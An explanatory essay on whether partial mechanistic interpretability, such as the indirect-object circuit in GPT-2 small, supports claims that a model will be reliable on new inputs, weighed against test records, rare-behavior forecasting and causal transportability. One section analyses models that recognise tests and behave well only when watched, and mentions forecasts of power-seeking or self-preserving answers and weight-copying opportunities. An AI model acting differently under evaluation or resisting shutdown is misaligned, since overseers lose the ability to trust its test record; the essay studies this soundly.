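# Partial interpretability as evidence that a neural network will be reliable on new kinds of input

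## What an interpretability account explains and what it leaves out

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following, so its developers find out what it does mostly by running it on test inputs. They count its successes and failures and use this test record to judge how it will do later. Interpretability research tries to describe the internal steps by which a network produces some behavior, and such a description is called an interpretability account. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for these accounts, which is that researchers understand a network's decisions when knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal.

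Suppose a model has passed its tests and someone claims it will also be reliable on inputs unlike the ones tested. The tests didn't cover such inputs, and researchers understand only part of how the model works. Whether their partial account adds support for the claim beyond the test results depends on what the account leaves out.

### Weights, layers and attention heads

Researchers like GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is tiny by current standards. It has about 124 million weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. The model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, depend on the input.

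Anyone who has a neural network's weights can reproduce every multiplication it performs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about the network. People still lack a description of the network that is both true and short enough to follow.

The model has 12 layers. At each token position it keeps 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer updates them by adding to their values. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. A head working at the end of a sentence gives a weight to each earlier token and brings over information mainly from the tokens with high weights, which it "attends" to. After the heads, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. The model has 144 heads and 12 MLPs in total.

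### The indirect object identification circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. They generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, filling the slots with common first names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the indirect object outscored the subject 99.3% of the time. That is an excellent record, but the model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, with most of the rest going to continuations other than the two names.

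A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a given behavior. Wang and colleagues claim that their circuit, which consists of 26 attention heads, finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

| Class of head | Number | Claimed role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
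| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by a second route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |
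| Negative name mover | 2 | Push the output away from the correct name |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one input's run into another's to test what that value does. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced one head's contribution, along one route through the network, with its value from a matching sentence about three unrelated people. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route mattered.

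This method can yield numerical predictions of what the network will do under conditions that never arise in ordinary use, as it did for the S-inhibition heads. The researchers ran the network on a sentence with the two names swapped in the first clause, then copied these heads' output into the run on the original sentence. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favored "John". When they copied the output from a sentence with different names in the same positions, the difference fell only to 2.45. The heads evidently pass on two signals, one about where the repeated name first appeared and a weaker one about which name it was. The logit difference after each swap is roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, with an average error of 7% of the normal difference. Each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal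 counts as 0 when the name is unrelated.

### Testing the account

An interpretability account can be convincing and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an account's plausibility, which is how convincing it is, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They argue that human judgment of an explanation measures only its plausibility.

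Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found an example of this difference on the same task in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts, and it failed on 42 of the 45 in which the object changing hands was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. One internal feature, a pattern of activations that a separate network had picked out and that was labeled "cryptographic keys", was strongly active on the failing prompts and almost inactive elsewhere. To test whether the model was confusing door keys with encryption keys, they ablated the feature, which means replacing its activity with an uninformative value to see what depends on it. Accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering. The feature accompanied the failures but, at that layer, did not account for them.

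A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's internal activity, can also detect information that the network doesn't use. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained one to tell failed runs from successful ones. It reached an AUC-ROC of 0.929, meaning that it ranked a random failed run above a random successful one about 93% of the time (0.5 would be guessing). The score shows that the activations contain information about failure, but an intervention is needed to find out whether the model uses it.

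Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by ablating everything outside it. Because zero is an arbitrary value, they replaced each head's activity with its average over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. Averaging removes information that varies among those sentences, such as which names appear, but keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that a name comes next. The account therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude more generally that the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

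The circuit was then tested against three criteria. F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, and C is the circuit running alone.

A circuit C is faithful if it performs about as well as the model M. On the performance measure F, M scored 3.56 and C scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which suffices, an account of only one scores perfectly on faithfulness but misses the other. The researchers therefore required that removing any set of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model leave their logit differences close together. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When they knocked out all three name mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

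"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit of 26 heads by removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, then measuring the gap between their logit differences. The circuit has about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so the researchers sampled them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built K by repeatedly adding whichever sampled head widened the gap most, found sets with a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

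Every head in the circuit met the minimality criterion, which requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head, there was some setting in which removing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, yet it failed the easy completeness tests that the full circuit passed. A faithfulness score alone is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found the whole circuit. The score also varied greatly when Miller and colleagues changed details of the ablation, such as whether to cut heads or the connections between them. It went from 87% to more than 100% in some variants. Even with the procedure fixed, the score differed widely between prompts. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference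 on them is close to zero.

Still, no amount of testing the model's outputs would have revealed these heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their training seed. All six solved the task with 98.9 to 99.8% accuracy. The smallest set of heads whose activations, when copied from another sentence, reliably made the model give that sentence's answer contained three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. Models with different mechanisms may behave differently on new inputs, though they need not, and their test accuracy does not reveal the difference in mechanism.

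### Four ways of being partial

The indirect object circuit is among the most thoroughly studied accounts of a language model's behavior, and it is partial in four separate respects.

GPT-2 small will continue any text, but the account covers only one behavior, on sentences in which one person gives something to another. This task was not chosen at random. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" and say that researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, while attempts on arbitrary behaviors have gone less well. Success on this task is therefore poor evidence of how much of the rest of the model the same effort could explain.

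Even for that one behavior, the account covers only part of the computation. Wang and colleagues' account does not describe the MLPs. Knocking out the later ones one at a time did little harm, but knocking out all the MLPs except the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so something in them is indispensable. Getting close to full faithfulness can also require a much larger circuit. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an automatic search on the same task in a conventionally trained model needed 1,000 connections between components to reach 85% faithfulness, 4,000 to reach 90%, and 16,000, about half of all the connections in the network, to reach 95%.

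The description is also coarse. It treats a whole attention head as having one job, although Sharkey and colleagues note that single heads often respond to several unrelated things. It includes a "position signal", but exactly what the signal encodes is unsettled; the researchers' best guess is the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. They only speculate about why the model has negative name movers, suggesting that hedging might spare it large penalties when it is wrong. Some coarseness is unavoidable, since a description as detailed as the network would be just as hard to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that any interpretation loses information and must deviate from the model's actual process on some inputs. They propose asking how faithful an account is for a particular task or region of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful or not.

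Finally, the evidence for the account comes from few kinds of input, here 15 sentence templates. This limit is independent of the other three, because a description could cover every component in fine detail and still have been tested only on a narrow set of sentences.

### New inputs and the claims about them

Inputs are out of distribution when they differ in kind or in frequency from the inputs used to check a model or an account of it. A change in kind causes different problems from a change in frequency.

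A change in frequency means that familiar inputs appear in new proportions. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sample, keys prompts made up 15% of the inputs, and the overall failure rate was about 20%. (They counted a run as a success only if the next word was the right name, so this figure is not comparable with the 99.3% above, which only compares two names.) If keys prompts rose to half of all inputs, and the model failed on each kind as often as before, the overall failure rate would rise to about 50%. Calculating this requires only the new proportions and a test record that lists failures by kind, not an understanding of the network.

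Someone must first think of the right kinds of input to test. The eight objects in these prompts were meant to be interchangeable, and the researchers found the keys effect only when they later split the results by object.

Reweighting test results cannot predict how a model will perform on a kind of input that the tests did not include. None of the 15 templates mentions the indirect object twice before the blank. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model which finds the answer by discarding repeated names should make more errors when both names repeat. They wrote passages with a short extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two people are introduced and before John hands something over. GPT-2 small scored the subject above the indirect object 23.4% of the time on these passages, against 0.7% on the ordinary templates. Adding an extra mention of the subject instead left the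 rate at 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the errors. The researchers had used their account to find a weakness that was absent from the test record, although they grant that someone could have found these sentences without it, given enough effort. The account did not explain how the model processes these sentences. The S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover, and Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the circuit no longer matches the full model on such prompts.

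"The model will be reliable on new inputs" can mean at least three things, and each requires a different degree of completeness from an interpretability account. It may be a claim about a failure rate, for instance that the model will err on less than 1% of inputs from some new population. This claim is about an average, so it can be true even if the model fails on some inputs.

A claim of reliability may be that the model will get one particular new input right. Average performance is weak evidence for that, and so is an account that is faithful on average, because faithfulness varied between the individual prompts that Miller and colleagues tested. The account would have to be faithful for inputs like the one in question.

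A reliability claim may also be that no input within a stated range will bring out some harmful behavior. One exception refutes it. Anyone who bases such a claim on an interpretability account has to address the components the account leaves out, including any that contribute little on every input examined so far. The backup name movers are a harmless example. In ordinary runs they usually do not carry the answer to the output, and researchers found them only because they had disabled the heads that do.

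## The case for relying on the test record

A test runs the whole network, including the parts that an interpretability account leaves out. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence in a test, every head and MLP performs the same computation it would perform on that sentence later, including those that Wang and colleagues did not describe. The tester can score the answer without knowing what any of these parts do. Testing therefore avoids the loss of detail that comes with any simplified description.

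Researchers also have to run the model to check their explanations of how it works. Wang and colleagues used their explanation of GPT-2 small to identify passages that might cause errors, those that mention both names twice, but they had to run the model on those passages to learn how often it fails. Someone who trusts only test records can accept interpretability as a source of ideas for tests and still deny that it adds any confidence after the tests have been run.

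*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, goes further and argues that there may be no way to predict a model's behavior short of running it. It borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from ecology. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can reach its future state without going through the steps in between. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating the time between, but ecologists have no comparable method for predicting what an invasive species will do to a forest. The post's author expects advanced AI systems to be like forests in this respect, so that the most efficient way to predict one is to run it in the exact environment where it will operate.

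That is an argument by analogy, without measurements on any neural network. Even if it is right, it favors testing only where testers can reproduce the environment. It implies that detailed forecasts about inputs nobody can run in advance will fail, whether they come from mechanisms or from test scores. The author does expect coarse models to predict some things out of distribution, much as physicists can relate a gas's temperature to its pressure without tracking its molecules. A commenter replied that interpretability might supply such coarse facts. If researchers found that a chess program searches through possible moves and gives high value to winning positions, they could guess, before seeing it play, that it plays well.

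### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

Reliabilism is the philosophical position behind this trust in testing. It holds that a person's belief is justified if it came from a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs, even if the person cannot explain how the process works. Alvin Goldman, who set out the position in 1979, compares such a process to an espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make one good cup by luck, but a good cup tomorrow is more likely if today's came from a reliable machine.

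Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply this to computer simulations in science. They call a process opaque to people who cannot access and check all the steps that justify its result. Most simulations have far too many steps for anyone to check, so if justification required checking them, scientists would have no right to believe their own simulations. Durán and Formanek conclude that the justification has to come from outside the process, and they list four sources of it. The first is verification and validation, which establish that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which identifies results on which many different models of the same system agree. The third is a history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence by itself. Unlike Goldman,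 they also want reasons for trusting each source, so a researcher who relies on a verification procedure has to be able to say why it is reliable.

Durán (2025) extends the reliabilist position to machine learning and opposes it to the view that people justify an algorithm's results by showing how its internal functions and variables produce them. Some of the support for the position does not carry over to language models, because verification can compare a simulation program with the written equations it solves, and a language model has no such specification. A reliabilist about language models therefore has to rely mostly on validation and on past successes and failures, which make up a test record.

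Medicine offers good precedents for relying on the test record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades without a settled explanation of its effect. But plausible theories of mechanism have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Many researchers expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the control group. These theories were partial accounts of a mechanism, and doctors would have done better to wait for the trial results.

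A good test record in medicine supports only a narrow use. A neural network trained on hospital data once ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The ranking was correct under existing practice because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. If a hospital had used the ranking to decide who needed intensive care, it would have turned away asthmatic patients who depended on that care. The network's accuracy on past patients was good evidence only for predicting deaths under existing practice.

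Durán and Formanek include this limit in their position. They write that a process reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all things being equal. They don't say how to tell whether two situations are similar, which is most of what we need to know for out-of-distribution inputs. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers reliabilism as one of several responses to opaque medical models, and says opacity is a problem partly because it can keep people from making sure that a model generalizes.

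### What a clean test record establishes

Statistics can replace "similar" with something exact. Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs in some population, and testers draw n inputs independently from that population. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n tests turn up no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests. The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, 3,000 tests would all pass at most 5% of the time. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

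The calculation requires no knowledge of the network and works for any network, but it depends on how the testers choose their inputs. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences, all built from 15 templates. The result is a very precise estimate of the failure rate for sentences built from those templates, but it puts no bound on the rate for English sentences in general.

If the mix of inputs changes between testing and use, but no input becomes more than W times as frequent, the failure rate can grow by a factor of at most W, because it is the combined frequency of all the inputs on which the model fails. The bound therefore rises from 3/n to 3W/n. With W = 50, 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 5%, and testers would need 150,000 clean tests to get back to 0.1%.

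This bound assumes the worst case, in which every failure falls on the inputs whose share grows most. In the example from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sample, the share of "the keys" prompts rose from 15% to half, so W was about 3.3 and the overall failure rate of 20% could have risen to at most about two thirds. Reweighting the failures by kind gave 50%. Testers who record failures by kind can estimate the new failure rate more closely than the bound does, provided they have thought of the right kinds. They also need to know W, which they can estimate from usage logs once people are using the model, but before that they have to guess what users will do.

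For inputs that never occur in testing, no finite W exists, and no number of clean tests limits the failure rate. The passages that repeated both names were such inputs. GPT-2 small's error rate on them was 23.4%, but the arithmetic would have allowed 100%. If testers know that unfamiliar kinds of input will make up at most 2% of use, those inputs can add at most 2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. That may be enough to support a claim about an average failure rate, but it doesn't support a claim about one particular new input or a claim that no input will bring out some harmful behavior.

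### Very low failure rates

Even when the mix of inputs stays the same, the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. Showing a failure rate below one in a million requires 3 million tests without a failure, all scored correctly. Aircraft engineers commonly aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even a thousand copies running at once would need more than 300 years.

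A clean record also supports weaker predictions than one might expect. Suppose someone initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m runs will also be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). So 3,000 clean tests give an even chance that the next 3,000 runs will be clean, and a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. Someone who started with a higher opinion of the system would get better odds, but would need reasons for that opinion besides the tests, because the calculation already includes them.

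Developers of language models face this limit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean a million failures for every billion queries.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

Jones and colleagues try to get around this by learning more from each test. Usually a tester samples one answer to a query and marks it as a pass or a failure. But a language model picks its words at random according to the probabilities it computes, so a query that it refuses today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled answer shows the behavior being tested for. Two queries can both pass an ordinary test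 even if this probability is one in a billion for the first and one in a thousand for the second. Near misses like the second query give testers information about failures that haven't happened yet.

The forecast concerns the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large n, −log Q(n) will often shrink as a power of n. In an invented example, the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves with a tenfold increase in queries. If it keeps halving, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻² and the worst in 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. A tester who saw no failures in a thousand queries could then expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that produces the behavior one time in ten.

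Jones and colleagues tested this by having a language model write queries asking for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set and compared the forecast with what they found in up to 90,000 further queries. For efficiency, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. Across all the settings, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

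They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given one of many system prompts, would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer gives a model for a particular application. These forecasts were more accurate, though the researchers caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

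This improves on the 3/n rule using only the model's outputs and their probabilities, whereas other researchers try to estimate rare behavior from a network's structure. The improvement depends on the assumption that the worst queries outside the test set continue the trend among the worst queries inside it. If a model misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears, and no test query comes close to that phrase, the test set contains no near misses and so no trend to extend. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extremes, and they did not look further than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold if attackers adjusted their queries to the model.

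### Extrapolating to a new distribution

Evidence that test scores predict performance on a different distribution comes mainly from image classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to modern neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images and on images from a shifted distribution. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a scale that stretches the ends, so that a step from 98% to 99% covers more distance than a step from 50% to 51%. On many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² in the table below is the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted images that the line accounts for.

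| Original images | New images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| The same | The originals with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Web photographs (ImageNet) | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
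| Animals photographed by camera traps | Photographs from other camera traps | 66 first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| The same | The same | 63 trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually dropped on the new images, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the same line relating accuracy on the original test images to accuracy on the new ones. Known theoretical guarantees are much weaker. They only bound the gap between the two accuracies by some measure of the distance between the distributions, so they allow almost any gap when that distance is large.

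To draw the line, however, researchers need correctly labeled images from the new distribution and many models already tested on them. They can then use another model's ordinary test score to predict how it will do on that distribution, but they can't predict how any model will do on a kind of input that nobody has tried.

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data sometimes fails. Miller, Taori and colleagues examined one such case using Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumor in images of tissue from breast cancer patients. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models that scored 95% on images from the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

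Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found on the same dataset that a better test score can go with worse performance on data from the new hospital (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*). To illustrate with an imaginary case, if cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the test photographs, but the other way around in the new ones, a model that relies more on the background will score better on the test and worse on the new photographs.

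Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their training seed and made 1,000 versions by retraining the last layer of each with different seeds and for 1 to 10 passes through the data. For nearly all of the ten networks, extra passes raised accuracy slightly on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. This inverse pattern became obvious when they produced another 24,000 versions with a method that pushes models to rely on different features from one another. It disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, which is roughly how an earlier study had chosen its models. They conclude that previous work had missed inverse patterns by sampling too narrow a range of models. They also found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five other datasets.

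Although the two accuracies usually rise together, this means a developer who picks the model with the best test record may be picking a worse one for the new inputs. The developer can't tell from the test record whether that has happened.

Language models raise a further difficulty, because their new inputs can differ from the old in many ways at once. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on one out-of-distribution test predicts success on another. They trained open models on a few examples of a task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The largest OPT model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, scored 96.1% on the kind of data it had trained on, 86.0% on one new dataset, and 49.7% on another, where guessing scores 50%. An OLMo 2 model of similar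 size scored 98.0% on the kind of data it had trained on and 69.6% on the dataset where OPT scored 49.7%, but on a third new dataset it scored 60.7% and OPT scored 76.8%. A tester with only one of those last two datasets would have ranked the models wrongly for the other.

Models that do well on familiar data tend to do well elsewhere, which could make scores on any two new datasets look related. Boglioni and colleagues therefore subtracted the performance expected from the familiar data and compared what remained. Scores on two datasets sometimes rose and fell together for one model but moved in opposite directions for another, and the pattern did not become more regular with larger models. They recommend testing on several new datasets, but by their own results, performance on the next one would still be uncertain. They studied only one task and no model with more than about 30 billion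 parameters.

Other methods estimate accuracy on new inputs without knowing the correct answers, for instance from how confident the model is. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they fail when the balance between groups changes in the new data and there is a strong spurious correlation, meaning that a feature goes along with the right answer in training for no lasting reason. On an image dataset split into groups without strong spurious correlations, the five methods tested did reasonably well, with rank correlations between predicted and actual performance averaging 0.64 to 0.79 (1 would be a perfect ordering). So these methods work worst on models that may have learned a shortcut, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

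Better test design can expose some of these failures in advance. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluated classifiers that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, to recognize malicious prompts. One of them, a simple probe, reached an AUC-ROC of 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets as its training prompts, but 0.912 when an entire dataset was held out at a time. It therefore ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one in about 9% of pairs, rather than 0.3%. Because the probe reads the model's internals, the result also counts against trusting such tools merely because they did well on familiar data.

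### Tests that a model can recognize

A network's computed probabilities depend only on its input, so a model cannot treat a test differently from real use if the two inputs are identical. In practice, they rarely are. Jones and colleagues, for example, asked Claude whether it was worth making changes that would temporarily shut it down, and offered two answers to choose from, which few users would do. If a model can detect such differences, it may behave well on tests and badly elsewhere, without anyone intending it.

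A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only on inputs it classifies as real use, and it classifies a share m of the tests as real use. Of n clean tests, only about mn could have revealed the misbehavior, so the W bound on the failure rate in use rises from 3/n to 3/(mn). If the model correctly identifies 90% of the tests, 3,000 clean tests count as only 300, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it identifies 99%, they count as 30 and the bound is 10%. If it identifies all of them, there is no bound. These figures assume that the misclassified tests are otherwise typical of real use.

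Testers can raise m by making tests look more like real use. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing tests from past conversations or a small trial release, so that their distribution matches that of real use. This works well for common requests but is much harder for rare, high-stakes situations, such as an opportunity for the model to copy its own weights to another computer, because past conversations contain few examples and staged ones may look artificial.

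The share m doesn't appear in the test record either. A model that is safe everywhere and a model that recognizes every test can produce the same 3,000 clean results. Asking a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use measures whether it can tell them apart when asked, not whether it does so unprompted and acts on the difference. The commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* described how researchers might find a computation inside a network that seems to check whether the network is still in a training sandbox, then change the result and see whether the model behaves differently. The commenter called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but it is an experiment that nobody could run with the test record alone.

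## The case for relying on a partly understood mechanism

Tests cover only the kinds of input that someone has tried, but a network's weights are the same for every input. Someone who knows what those weights do therefore knows something that stays true on new inputs. This is the main reason to think that understanding a mechanism could support claims that testing can't.

Researchers know only part of what the weights do, but suppose they have found that a model computes a value v from certain features of the input and uses v to produce its answer. They can then work out how the answer should change when a new input differs in those features, and they can expect other differences not to affect it. Someone who has only the model's test results has no basis for telling these two kinds of difference apart.

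One controlled intervention can show that a feature matters, but showing that nothing else does takes much more evidence. Researchers have to rule out every other route from the input to the answer, and a partial account leaves some routes unexamined. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that repeating both names would cause errors. Their account gave no reason to expect errors when the object changed hands, yet GPT-2 small failed on nearly all of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's prompts about "the keys". (Some of those failures may fall outside the account, which covers only the choice between two names.) Claiming that a model will be reliable on new inputs mostly means claiming that the changes won't matter, which is the harder thing to show.

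### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar problem when they study rats because they can't run an experiment on people. To apply the result to people, they need to know that the human mechanism is similar in the relevant respects. But if they knew the human mechanism that well, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

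Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where the two species are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison that some molds produce, causes liver cancer readily in rats but rarely in mice. Both animals' livers turn the poison into a reactive compound, but mice are much better at neutralizing it. Toxicologists can study that one step in human liver tissue, without exposing anyone to aflatoxin, to decide which animal is the better guide to people.

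The circle is easier to escape with a neural network because researchers study the same network whose behavior they want to predict, so they don't have to establish that the target has the same parts. They can also intervene on the network while it processes a new input, which biologists can't do with people.

The same weights can implement different mechanisms on different inputs, and some mechanisms, like GPT-2 small's backup name movers, stay mostly idle in ordinary runs. So researchers need to know whether a new input engages the mechanism they understand. If they can run the network on that input, they can check, but looking at the answer takes less work, so checking the mechanism is worthwhile only when the answer is hard to judge. If they can't run the input in advance, they need to know which inputs engage which mechanisms, and that takes much more knowledge of the network than an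 account of one mechanism provides.

### Carrying causal knowledge between settings

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, stated a version of this problem mathematically. Suppose researchers have run an experiment in one population and want to know what the same treatment would do in another, where they can only observe. Pearl and Bareinboim call the effect transportable if the researchers can calculate it from the experiment and those observations.

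Their method starts from a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The researchers then mark every variable that may behave differently in the two populations, and the marked diagram is called a selection diagram. They assume that every unmarked variable works the same way in both.

In one example from *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), the populations differ only in their ages. Let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z a person's age, and write do(x) for giving everyone the treatment, as opposed to observing who happens to take it. P stands for probabilities in the first population and P* for those in the second. Then

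P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Researchers can weight the experimental effect at each age by how common that age is in the new population. Testers can reweight their results in the same way when familiar inputs appear in new proportions.

Reweighting can also be a mistake. In another of the examples, both populations have the same ages, but z is something that depends on age differently in each, such as a test score. The spread of z again differs between them, but the experimental result carries over unchanged, and reweighting by z would make it wrong. The researchers can't tell from the data on z alone which case they are in, so they need the diagram.

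The general theorem is that an effect is transportable if the rules of Pearl's causal calculus can rewrite it so that the marked differences appear only in terms that need no experiment. Researchers can then learn everything relevant that has changed by observing the new population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a criterion for deciding whether an effect is transportable in any diagram, and in some diagrams it is not.

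For a network with fixed weights, the marks can point only at the input, which is the same-weights argument in formal terms. Let v be the value that an account describes, and let b stand for everything else about the input that might reach the answer by another route. The average effect of setting v, as measured on the old inputs, is

P(y | do(v)) = Σ_b P(y | v, b) · P(b)

On new inputs, P*(b) replaces P(b). If b has no influence on the answer, the result stays the same and the account still applies. If b does influence the answer, researchers need to know what the network does for each b that occurs, and they have no measurements for any b that never appeared in their tests. The mathematics also assumes that the diagram is correct. A missing arrow means that one thing has no influence on another, but in a partial account an arrow may be missing only because nobody has looked for that influence.

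### A network that adds

In arithmetic, anyone can check both a network's answers and an explanation of how it computes them. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small network of the same general type as GPT-2, with one layer and three attention heads, to add two five-digit numbers. They trained it on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, too few for memorization to explain its success.

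People add from right to left so that each carry is ready when they need it. This network writes the leftmost digit of the answer first, before it has written any of the digits that might send a carry there. From attention patterns and ablations, Quirke and Barez concluded that it produces a digit in the middle of the answer as follows:

1. One head adds the two digits in that column and ignores carries, which gives ten possible results.
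2. Another head determines whether the next column to the right sums to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less than 9.
3. The remaining head determines whether the column after that sums to 10 or more.
4. The MLP turns each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations into an answer digit. They did not confirm this step by experiment.

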